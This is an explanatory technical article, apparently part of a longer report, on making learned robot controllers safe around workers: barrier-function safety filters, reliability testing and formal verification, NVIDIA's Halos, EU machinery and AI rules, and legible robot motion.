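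In the laboratory, a motion-tracking system located the person. A factory would need a sensor that also works for passers-by, and simpler sensors such as light curtains make the robot more cautious. A proof also does not cover how often the computer running the shield breaks down, which is the kind of failure that a performance level rates.

### Control barrier functions

The third design changes a proposed action by as little as possible. Engineers define a control barrier function, h, which measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Janwani, Daş and colleagues (2023), in *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, set out the general condition that every action has to meet. In its simplest form, with a constant gain γ, it is:

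rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The margin h may shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its current value, so it must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. A robot that starts on the safe side and always meets this condition therefore stays there.

The filter then solves an optimisation problem many times per second:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to the condition on h

Here u_proposed is the action from the learned controller, and u is the action the robot carries out. If the proposed action already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it picks the nearest action that does.

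Suppose the handover arm has to keep its gripper at least 0.3 m away from a colleague who is not part of the handover. The barrier function is the gap minus 0.3 m, and the gain is 2 per second. If the gripper approaches at speed v and the colleague approaches at speed w, the gap shrinks at v + w, and the condition becomes:

v ≤ 2 × (gap − 0.3) − w

At a gap of 1.2 m, with the colleague standing still, the gripper may approach at up to 1.8 m/s. If the VLA proposes 1 m/s, the filter does nothing. At a gap of 0.5 m, the cap is 0.4 m/s, so the filter slows the gripper to that speed. If the colleague then approaches at 0.5 m/s, the cap drops to −0.1 m/s, so the gripper has to retreat at 0.1 m/s.

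The guarantee fails if the sensor is wrong. The last three rows of the table show what happens if the sensor overestimates the gap by 0.2 m.

| True gap | Measured gap | Colleague's approach speed | Permitted approach speed of the gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 0 | 1.8 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0 | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | −0.1 m/s (retreat) |
| 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 0 | 0.8 m/s |
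| 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 0 | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0 | 0 |

When the true gap reaches the 0.3 m minimum, the filter still lets the gripper approach at 0.4 m/s. The gripper stops about 0.1 m from the colleague, even though the measured gap meets the condition throughout. Engineers can correct for this by adding the largest possible sensor error, 0.2 m, to the minimum gap, making it 0.5 m. The gripper then stays at least 0.3 m away even in the worst case, but it stops 0.2 m earlier than necessary when the sensor is accurate.

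Ignoring the person's movement has a similar effect. If the colleague walks in at 0.5 m/s but the filter treats them as stationary, the gap shrinks to about 0.05 m before the gripper retreats at their speed.

The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A heavy mobile robot that can brake at only 1 m/s² needs 1.62 m to stop from 1.8 m/s. The filter would allow that speed at a gap of 1.2 m, where the robot has only 0.9 m left before it reaches the limit. Retreating may also be impossible if the arm is already fully folded back.

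Backup control barrier functions account for the limits of the robot's motors. Engineers choose a simple backup manoeuvre that the robot can physically perform, such as stopping or turning away. At every step, the filter predicts the path the robot would follow if it started this manoeuvre now. That path has to stay safe for a set time and end in a region where the backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The filter then changes the proposed action as little as possible while ensuring that the backup manoeuvre remains safe to use.

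Janwani and colleagues tested the idea on a tracked robot steered by a human driver. The robot had three backup manoeuvres: turning away and driving on, moving straight away from the obstacle, and turning towards it and reversing. A neural network chose among them by estimating what the driver wanted. The network, trained on 19,000 data points, picked the right manoeuvre 97% of the time. The safety margin stayed positive throughout the reported run.

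The "human-robot collaboration" in the paper's title is between the robot and its driver. The obstacle was a stationary traffic cone, so the experiment is not evidence that the method protects bystanders. But it shows a sensible way to use a learned component in a safety system. Each backup manoeuvre avoids the obstacle by itself, and the filter is supposed to check a new manoeuvre before switching to it. A network error should therefore inconvenience the driver without endangering anyone.

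### Filters around vision-language-action models

Researchers have recently started to put barrier functions around VLAs. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) adds one to an existing VLA, π0.5, without retraining it. A vision-language model first names an object that the arm should avoid, and the system estimates the object's position and shape from camera images. The barrier function then keeps five egg-shaped volumes around the gripper, wrist and forearm away from the object. The calculation takes about 2 ms on a laptop processor.

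In simulations with stationary and moving objects, the filter cut the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the share in which the arm finished its task without a collision from 29.4% to 50.4%. On a small physical arm, the filter cut the number of episodes with a collision from 11 out of 16 to 3 out of 16.

These are large improvements, but a safeguard for people can't allow a collision in a quarter of episodes. Agarwal and Raghunathan treat the reduction as an experimental result and claim no guarantee, because the cameras only estimate the object's shape and the filter updates the object's position only periodically. The elbow and upper arm have no protection. Sometimes no action satisfies all the conditions, and the system then carries out the VLA's original action, so it does not fail safely.

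The objects in the simulation also moved at only 50 mm per second. The filter updates their positions every quarter of a second, so they moved just over a centimetre between updates, while a person walking at 1.6 m/s would move 40 cm.

Picking the nearest safe action can also leave the robot stuck. If a toolbox blocks the way to the worker, the filter may stop the arm at the toolbox's edge while the VLA keeps commanding it forward. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the safety condition but adds a preference for actions that lead around the obstacle and back to the task.

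Interventions can also make the VLA perform worse. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter can push the robot into situations unlike the demonstrations the VLA learned from. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. For example, after the filter nudges the arm sideways, the VLA may receive a camera view it has never encountered and propose another bad action, which the filter must also correct. The paper's remedy is to train the VLA on more varied demonstrations so that it can recover after an intervention.

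### Learning to recognise a spill

Distance alone doesn't capture every hazard. If the worker asks the arm for a mug of coffee, the arm could stay a safe distance from everyone and still spill hot liquid by tilting the mug. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions barrier filters for VLAs that enforce "semantic" constraints, which depend on what objects are as well as where they are. But it is hard to write a formula for when coffee will spill.

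Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a filter to recognise such failures from camera images. The filter relies on a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, z, and predicts how z will change after an action. A second network, trained on images labelled safe or unsafe, assigns each z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if something has already spilled. The filter then estimates a value V:

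V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

V is the lowest margin the robot would reach if it took the best possible actions from now on. V can be negative before any spill is visible, for example when the arm has tilted a mug so quickly that coffee will spill whatever the robot does next. The filter therefore has to take over while V is still just above zero. Unlike a failure detector, which only estimates whether the controller is failing at its task, the filter also supplies an action that should avoid the failure.

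The researchers tested the filter on a real arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. They report that it reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a controller trained by imitation alone, which leaves more than a third of the failures. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution of the equation would guarantee safety only with respect to the data used to train the networks. If that data contained no mugs with loose lids, the filter could easily misjudge one.

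Later papers identify further weaknesses. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that the world model can "hallucinate" in unfamiliar situations, predicting a safe outcome for an action that ends in failure. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows a filter that prevented spills but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. It attributes part of the problem to training on only two labels, safe and unsafe, which leaves the filter poor at distinguishing safer actions from riskier ones until just before a failure.

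A fixed definition of failure also does not suit a robot that takes new instructions. While a robot is in use, *AnySafe* (2025) lets users give it an image of what to avoid. *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2022) proposes, but does not test, filters that learn from each person's ratings of what feels safe, such as how fast a robot may toss them an object. The filters would work alongside standard safety limits, which matters because people may become comfortable with a robot faster than it becomes safe.

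### When the robot picks the wrong fallback

A fallback can cause harm if the robot misjudges what has just happened. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

Pulling over was a fallback meant to get a damaged vehicle out of traffic. Cruise told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in its recall report that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and therefore commanded the car to leave the lane instead of staying where it was. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

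A filter that keeps the car away from tracked people could not have prevented this second movement, because the software was not tracking anyone under the car. Because the software had several fallbacks to choose from, the outcome also depended on whether it interpreted the crash correctly. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact but terrible when a person is under the car. Staying put, however, blocks traffic and may lead to another collision.

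The handover arm could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Lifting the arm would free a worker's hand that the gripper has pinned against the bench, but if the gripper has caught the worker's glove, lifting the arm would pull the hand up too.

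## Testing, proving and certifying learned components

A safety filter needs accurate information about where people are. If the handover arm's camera system misses a crouching colleague, the filter may approve a movement it should have blocked. Engineers therefore need evidence about the learned components, such as the VLA that proposes movements or a neural network that finds people in camera images and triggers the stop. They can test either one, and they can also prove mathematical facts about small networks. A certifier then has to decide whether the evidence is enough.

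### How many hours without a failure

The simplest test is to run the robot and count dangerous failures. If none occur in N hours, the true failure rate could still be above zero, because a robot that sometimes fails can get through N hours by chance. The result is evidence only against failure rates high enough to make N hours without a dangerous failure implausible.

If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−λN). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

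e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / N ≈ 3/N

Five robot arms that each run 2,000 hours a year collect 10,000 hours in a year. If they have no dangerous failures in that time, engineers can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the dangerous failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 hours. PL d requires a rate below one in a million hours, which is 300 times lower. Showing that by testing alone takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is about 340 years for one robot running continuously, or almost three and a half years for 100 robots.

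Even a good robot may not pass. A robot that fails once per million hours on average has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure, and one that is ten times as reliable still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once. After a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, so the engineers need 4.7 million hours in total.

Hours are also a poor unit for testing a person detector, because it can miss someone only when someone is there. Testers can count approaches instead. By the same rule, 3,000 approaches without a miss show that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. If people come near the arm ten times an hour, that rate could still mean one miss every 100 hours. Reducing this to one miss per million hours requires a miss rate of 1 in 10 million, which takes 30 million approaches without a miss to show.

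Those approaches have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second collects 3,000 images of a worker in under two minutes, but the images are nearly identical, so they are weak evidence about a different worker in a different jacket.

The rule also assumes that conditions and software stay the same. If the factory moves the bench under a skylight, the earlier hours may not show how the robot performs in the new glare. If developers retrain the VLA, the count starts again unless they have separate reason to believe the new version is no worse. A fleet of 100 robots that receives a new model every month collects only about 73,000 hours per version. If no failures occur in that time, the data support an upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 24,000 hours.

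### Simulation and accelerated testing

Simulation largely removes the time problem. A thousand simulated arms running at ten times real speed complete 3 million hours in under two weeks, and engineers can repeat the test after every update. But the resulting bound applies only to the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out reflections from a metal bench, the detector may have a weakness that engineers can't find by running the simulation longer.

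Engineers can compare a simulator with reality, but the failures that matter are so rare that there are few real ones to compare. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. If a simulated arm hits someone, engineers can recreate the scene at a real bench with a dummy and see whether the arm hits it too.

In accelerated testing, engineers can wear out hardware quickly, for example by switching a contactor far more often than a factory would. With a neural network, they concentrate on difficult situations instead.

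Suppose strong glare affects one approach in 1,000. Testers would have to record 3 million ordinary approaches to get 3,000 with glare, but they can instead stage 3,000 under a bright lamp. If the detector misses nobody in those, they have shown it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in glare. Glare then causes at most one miss per million approaches overall.

This shortcut works only if the testers know how common glare is. If it really affects one approach in 100, it could cause ten times as many misses. They also have to think of testing for glare. A list of difficult situations for a driverless taxi could easily have left out a pedestrian trapped underneath the car, as happened in the Cruise accident.

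### Proving facts about a neural network

Formal verification means trying to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range, including untested ones. One common method, bound propagation, calculates the range of possible outputs from the range of possible inputs, layer by layer.

Imagine a tiny network that sets the arm's speed, in metres per second, from a single number: the gap d, in metres, between the gripper and the worker's hand. It has two neurons, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

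neuron 1 = max(0, 2d − 0.2)

neuron 2 = max(0, 2d − 0.6)

speed = neuron 1 − neuron 2

Engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.5 m/s when the gap is between 0 and 0.5 m.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Gap d | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2d − 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2d − 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |

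The calculated maximum is 0.8 m/s, so the proof fails even though the network never commands that speed. Neuron 1 reaches 0.8 only at a gap of 0.5 m, and neuron 2 is zero only at gaps of 0.3 m or less. The method treats the two neurons separately, so it includes combinations of values that cannot occur.

The engineers can fix this by splitting the range at 0.3 m, where neuron 2 switches on. Below 0.3 m, neuron 2 is zero and neuron 1 is at most 0.4, so the speed is at most 0.4 m/s. Above 0.3 m, both neurons are active, and the verifier can use their formulas instead of their ranges, which gives a speed of (2d − 0.2) − (2d − 0.6) = 0.4 m/s. The speed is therefore at most 0.4 m/s at every gap in the range.

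Splitting also makes verification require much more computation. In the worst case, each neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2^300 cases. Verification tools avoid most of this work by splitting only where the rough bounds are too loose.

A well-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise a drone on how to avoid other aircraft. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved properties of these networks. One of these properties is that, within a set range of distances and speeds, the network never advises that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

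Verification tools have since handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but only on narrow questions, such as whether slight changes in pixel brightness could change the label. Controllers are harder to verify because every action affects what the robot senses next. The verifier has to track a range of possible states through the robot's physics and back into the network at each step, and the range tends to grow. By 2025–2026, proofs about complete feedback loops still mostly involved networks of up to a few thousand neurons that read a handful of measurements, such as angles and speeds. A VLA, which has billions of weights and reads camera images, is far beyond what these methods can verify.

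### Why "do not hurt the person" is hard to state

A faster verifier would still need a precise statement to prove. The speed limit in the two-neuron example is easy to state because the gap is one of the network's inputs. A VLA is not given the gap and might instead receive an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Nobody can write a formula that picks out the images in which a hand is within half a metre of the gripper. Engineers could train a second neural network to do this, but the proof would then depend on that network being right.

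Researchers often prove only that a learned component's output for one photograph stays nearly the same if every pixel changes slightly. This is useful against camera noise. But if a worker in the photograph moves 5 cm to the left, many pixels change too much for the proof to cover the new image.

Another approach uses a generative network that produces images from a few numbers, such as the worker's position and the brightness of the room. The verifier can then check the controller for every combination of those numbers. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and a real camera will produce others.

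The VLA's outputs raise the same difficulty. They are arm movements, and whether "10 cm forward" injures someone depends on where the person is and how the bracket is oriented in the gripper.

Thumm and Althoff's shield avoids these problems because it works with measured positions instead of images. But on a factory floor, those positions may come from a neural network that detects people in camera images, which makes the network part of the safety function.

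### Should a learned detector trigger the stop?

Many engineers would keep neural networks out of safety functions. A laser scanner, for example, works without one because it only has to detect that something is in its zone. It reacts to a cardboard box as it would to a person, which delays the work but injures nobody.

One reason for caution about learned components is that engineers can estimate a scanner's failure rate from its parts, but not that of a network that recognises people. In Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*, David Brandt, technology chief of Teradyne Robotics, which owns Universal Robots, gives a common but weaker version of this argument, that safety is a deterministic process while AI is probabilistic. The distinction is not quite that clean, because performance levels are themselves based on probabilities.

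Supporters of learned detection reply that conventional sensors miss people too. According to Automation World, most robots rely on laser scanners that cover a single horizontal plane and can miss someone who isn't standing upright. The scanners also can't distinguish a head from a hand, although the robot's permitted speed depends on which one the arm might touch. Brandt himself expects AI to improve the detection of operators, and his company is working with AI firms on virtual fences that a robot cannot cross.

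Better conventional sensors could settle part of the argument. Sonair sells what it claims is the first safety-rated 3D ultrasonic sensor for autonomous robots, which detects people and objects at any height. This would help with the crouching worker, but the sensor alone would not identify an object at shoulder height as a person's face.

A learned detector needs far less evidence that it is reliable if it can only add stops, because a miss then leaves the worker with the same scanner protection as before. But extra stops do not make the robot more productive, so the commercial benefit comes from letting the detector overrule a scanner or raise a speed limit, and in those roles a miss can injure someone.

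Engineers can reduce the testing they need by adding a second sensor and stopping the arm if either one detects a person. Suppose tests show that the learned detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches and the other sensor fewer than 1 in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same person in fewer than 1 in 10 million approaches. At ten approaches an hour, that is less than one miss per million hours. Testing the sensors separately takes about 33,000 approaches instead of the 30 million needed to test the combined rate directly, but confidence in that rate drops from 95% to about 90% because either sensor's bound could be wrong.

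The calculation assumes that the two sensors fail independently, which may not be true. If a stack of boxes hides the worker from both sensors in one approach out of 100,000, the combined miss rate is at least 100 times the calculated rate. Engineers have to look for such shared causes directly, because testing each sensor separately will not reveal them.

Alvarez, Koopman and Trapp, who organised a seminar on the subject, write of "divergent philosophies" among safety engineers and machine-learning researchers. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues take a middle position in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2023), arguing that existing safety processes still apply but need additional methods where machine learning handles perception and decisions. *Rethinking robotic safety*, an opinion article in Robotics 24/7, calls for combining intelligent perception with a deterministic "safety kernel". In such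 a design, a learned detector reports what it finds, and a small program with fixed rules decides what the robot may do.

### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

Halos for Robotics, which NVIDIA (2026) announced in June 2026, follows this pattern. It combines a computer module, an operating system and a design for monitoring robots with cameras mounted around the building. According to NVIDIA, the camera system works in four steps:

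1. A neural network detects and tracks people and vehicles in the camera images.
2. A monitor checks whether the network's results are still trustworthy. It looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and conditions unlike the training data, such as dimmed lights.
3. Another program combines the reports from several cameras, passes on those with high confidence and discards any that arrive too late.
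4. A program with fixed rules stops the robot, changes its speed or lets it continue. It runs on a separate part of the chip with its own power and clock, so a crash in the AI software should not affect it.

NVIDIA's main example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors can detect the walls as obstacles, which makes it move very slowly or stop. When the cameras show that the forklift is inside and nobody is in the loading area, Halos switches off the forklift's onboard protection. Halos switches it back on when somebody enters the area or the monitor reports a problem with the images.

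In this example, the learned detector can remove protection. If it misses a worker walking in, the forklift keeps operating with its own safety sensors muted. The monitor should notice steam or darkness, but both the detector and the monitor might miss a person in an unusual posture under good lighting. The confidence threshold could also make the system less safe. Requiring high confidence makes sense for a report that the area is empty, but it could suppress a correct warning that someone has entered. Customers can adapt this logic, so they bear part of the responsibility.

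NVIDIA claims that the result is faster and safer than onboard sensors alone, but doesn't report how often it misses people. It describes the chip's safety section as capable of SIL 3, the second-highest of four reliability levels in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. That grade covers hardware faults and how carefully engineers developed the hardware, so a chip that meets it can still run software that is poor at detecting people.

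Halos was also at an early stage when it launched. NVIDIA offered the software as early access, and the German testing company TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the hardware and software to see whether they were ready for certification. TÜV Rheinland had already inspected the safety concept for the forklift example, but even a sound concept needs evidence that the detector works in a particular warehouse. NVIDIA supplies simulated camera images for testing, though these have the usual limits of simulation. NVIDIA's own accredited laboratory can inspect customers' products, and an outside agency then decides on the final certificate. Agility, which makes humanoid robots, is the first company to adopt parts of Halos.

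### Standards for AI in safety functions

Certifiers have few criteria for assessing such a detector. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI. A neural network can be part of the safety function, as in the camera detector that stops the arm. A conventional safety function, such as a scanner, can protect people from an AI-controlled machine, such as a VLA-driven arm. Engineers can also use AI to design safety functions.

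TR 5469 is a technical report that describes risks and methods but sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail. Its planned successor, TS 22440, would set requirements in the first of its three parts. The second part offers guidance on the same three uses of AI, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and the third gives examples. ISO/IEC's project record shows that the third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, and NVIDIA was still describing the specification as upcoming in June.

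In 2024, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7009, a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Its working group set out to provide procedures for measuring and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. This could help engineers assess what the arm does after its detector reports a fault, but it does not solve the problem of a detector that misses someone without reporting a fault.

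### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. One of its high-risk categories is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Another covers such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine.

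For these categories, a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to assess products, must always check the product. Manufacturers of ordinary person-detecting devices need an outside assessment only if they have not fully applied harmonised standards, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026).

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". In *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* (2025), the testing company Intertek notes that most deployed models stay frozen after training, but argues that a frozen model may still count as self-evolving if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Gowling WLG goes further and expects mandatory certification for any machine that uses machine learning for safety functions.

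The wording also supports a narrower reading. Elsewhere in the regulation, the European Union refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the intended evolution of its behaviour over its life. Those phrases fit software that changes after sale better than a frozen network. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from the broader reading. The European Commission's official guide might settle the matter, but IBF Solutions reports that it exists only as draft chapters. The choice of reading may make little practical difference for a new kind of learned detector, because the manufacturer would need an outside assessment anyway if no harmonised standards covered it.

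These categories apply only to machine learning that performs a safety function, so a VLA that moves the handover arm while a conventional safety controller protects the worker falls outside them. The arm must still meet the general requirements, including the one that a machine must not drop or eject a piece it is holding. If the machine counts as self-evolving, its control system must also keep it within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

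Retraining the VLA does not automatically restart the legal process either. The regulation treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. A planned monthly update may therefore leave the robot's legal approval intact but make much of the earlier test evidence outdated.

### How the 2026 omnibus changed the rules for machinery

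The EU's AI Act would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "AI omnibus", changed the law so that most of these requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

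In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation criticises the change, warning of a two-year limbo and arguing that standards cannot create protections that the law does not contain.

The European Union postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products to the same date in August 2028, so the delay is less of a special case than this suggests. The unions have a stronger point about the content of the new rules. Nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry over requirements on matters such as training data quality, which the Machinery Regulation does not cover in comparable detail.

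The unions illustrate their concern with an imagined forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to enable recording of how safety software reaches its decisions, and to keep the data for a year, but only for machines with self-evolving behaviour. The law does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so if the brake's neural network is frozen, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer has to record anything.

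## Explaining the robot to workers and investigators

In the unions' forklift example, the driver needed a warning early enough to act on, and an investigator needs to find out afterwards why the brake failed. Explanations of a robot's behaviour can serve either purpose, but an investigator can take weeks to study a log, while a worker beside a moving arm has to notice a message, understand it and move within a second or so.

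### How an explanation could prevent an injury

An explanation doesn't change what the arm does. It can prevent an injury only by changing what a person does.

If the worker at the bench can tell that the arm is about to reach for the tray, they can keep their fingers clear. If they know the arm has stopped because a colleague is standing behind it, they are less likely to assume a fault, lean in to look and press restart. If they know why the arm keeps stopping, they may ask an engineer to move a badly placed scanner instead of covering it up. In the accident OSHA describes involving a sensor reflector, a display showing that the robot was only waiting for a light beam might have kept the worker from cleaning the reflector.

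An explanation has to be correct and arrive while the worker still has time and room to move. A robot arm moving at 1 m/s completes a 60 cm reach before a loudspeaker could finish saying "I am reaching for the tray". Spoken and written explanations are therefore mainly useful before a movement or after a stop. During the movement, the worker has to rely on lights, sounds or the motion itself.

### Legible motion

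*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion, which people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

Moving the way people expect can conflict with showing them early where the robot is going. If a tray is close to a worker's hand, people expect the gripper to go straight to one or the other, but the two straight paths look much the same at first.

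The model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. It gives every path a cost, such as its length, and calculates how likely each goal G seems to someone who has watched only part of the movement:

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

Here S is the starting point, Q is the gripper's current position, and C is the cost of the path between them. V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the lowest possible costs of reaching the goal from Q and from S. P(G) is how likely the observer considered the goal beforehand, and Z scales the results to add up to 1. C is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, leaving how much closer the movement has brought the gripper to each goal.

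Suppose the worker's hand and the tray are both 60 cm in front of the gripper, with the hand 15 cm to the right and the tray 15 cm to the left. At first, the worker thinks the gripper is equally likely to be heading for either one. Every 10 cm of path adds one unit of cost. The gripper is heading for the hand and has moved 20 cm forward.

| Gripper's sideways position | Distance left to the hand | Distance left to the tray | Probability that the goal is the hand |
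|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm to the right (straight path) | 41 cm | 45 cm | 59% |
| 15 cm to the right | 40 cm | 50 cm | 73% |
| 30 cm to the right | 43 cm | 60 cm | 85% |

According to the model, the worker can recognise the goal sooner if the gripper swings out to the right first. Dragan and Srinivasa did not program this exaggeration. It appeared when their software searched for the path with the highest legibility score, which is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

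legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, so that it falls to zero as the movement ends.

In the model, the wider swing in the last row of the table makes the goal clearer, but a real person may conclude that an arm heading off to the side is broken or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa found that too much exaggeration confused people and made them less confident, so they set an upper limit on the path's cost. In another of their examples, the legible path also passed closer to an obstacle than the expected one. If that obstacle were a colleague, making the arm's goal clearer to one person would put another in more danger, so a safety controller still has to check the exaggerated path.

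The researchers recruited 432 people online for their first test. Some watched videos of a dot, a robot or a human reaching for one of two objects, and stopped the video once they knew which one it was reaching for. On a score that combined speed and correctness, legible motion averaged 6.75 and predictable motion 5.73. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. The researchers call the effect small.

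The researchers also had trouble establishing what people expect of a robot. When they asked five people how the two-armed robot would reach for a bottle, each described a different path and gave a different reason. One person thought the robot would push against the other object for support.

### Experiments beside moving robots

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person collected the ingredients that matched the colour. When the cups were close together, participants recognised the right one in 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion. When the cups were far apart, the type of motion made no difference.

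Participants did not complete the order significantly faster, partly because some looked back at the robot to check their guess. They also felt equally safe with both kinds of motion. With a third kind, which avoided collisions but was otherwise erratic, participants took much longer to work out which cup the robot was reaching for. Most still worked comfortably beside it, possibly because the laboratory setting made them trust the robot too much. How safe people feel therefore does not reliably show how well they understand a robot arm's motion.

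In a corridor, a person needs to know which side the robot will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) reports a test of this in a hallway 2 m wide. Forty-five people walked back and forth while a robot came towards them at up to 0.33 m/s. Another 45 did the same while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The researchers used the recorded paths to calculate how long before their closest approach the person and robot were securely on course to pass at least 0.8 m apart.

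| What the robot's motion signalled | Attentive people | Distracted people | Robot's share of the avoidance (attentive people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing whichever side was emerging | 1.63 s | 2.35 s | 23% |
| Passing side, chosen at random | 1.22 s | not tested | 18% |
| Passing side, chosen from the person's predicted path | 1.16 s | 1.78 s | 19% |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 0.81 s | 14% |
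| Destination | 0.08 s | not tested | 9% |

The attentive people walked at about 1.1 m/s, so 1.63 s means they and the robot had settled how to pass while still about 2.3 m apart. Without a signal, they were only about 0.4 m apart by the time they settled it. Signalling the destination did not help, presumably because anyone in a corridor can already see where the robot is going.

Much of this did not show up in the participants' own ratings. Attentive people did not report being able to tell any sooner where the robot was going, and distracted people rated all the robots about the same.

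Still, the timings may not reflect communication alone. A robot that moves aside early makes room even if the person doesn't notice, and the robots that signalled a side also did more of the avoiding. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are hard to separate, and they chose the timing measure only after the experiment.

Low speeds are another limitation of this research. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested legible motion with an arm that moved at no more than 5 cm/s. It asked 15 people how intuitive the robot's behaviour was and how well they had collaborated with it. At that speed, someone who misreads the arm has plenty of time to move away. Neither the tea experiment nor the hallway experiment measured injuries or contacts as an outcome, so their results are evidence for earlier recognition and smoother movement, which might reduce injuries.

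### Lights, projected paths and spoken reasons

Lamps, beeps and short status messages are simpler than legible motion because they do not require changing the arm's path. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) note in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* that robots mainly use such signals to communicate about safety. Workers can seldom learn from these signals why the robot stopped or what would let it continue.

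A robot's face can also send signals, intended or not. Eder and colleagues suggest that people expect a robot with eyes to look at the task it shares with them. A humanoid with a decorative face could therefore mislead a worker if it stares past them during a handover.

Projectors and augmented-reality headsets can show the arm's planned path and the edge of its safety zone. *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) cites a study by Hietanen and colleagues in which such displays cut the robot's idle time by more than half and the total task time by 20 to 24%. The study compared these setups with workstations where people and robots did not collaborate, so part of the gain may have come from sharing the work. The displays could reduce or increase injuries, since people who can see the edge of a zone may stay out of it or work right up to it.

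With a VLA, such displays can show only the current chunk of movement, and the next one may go somewhere else.

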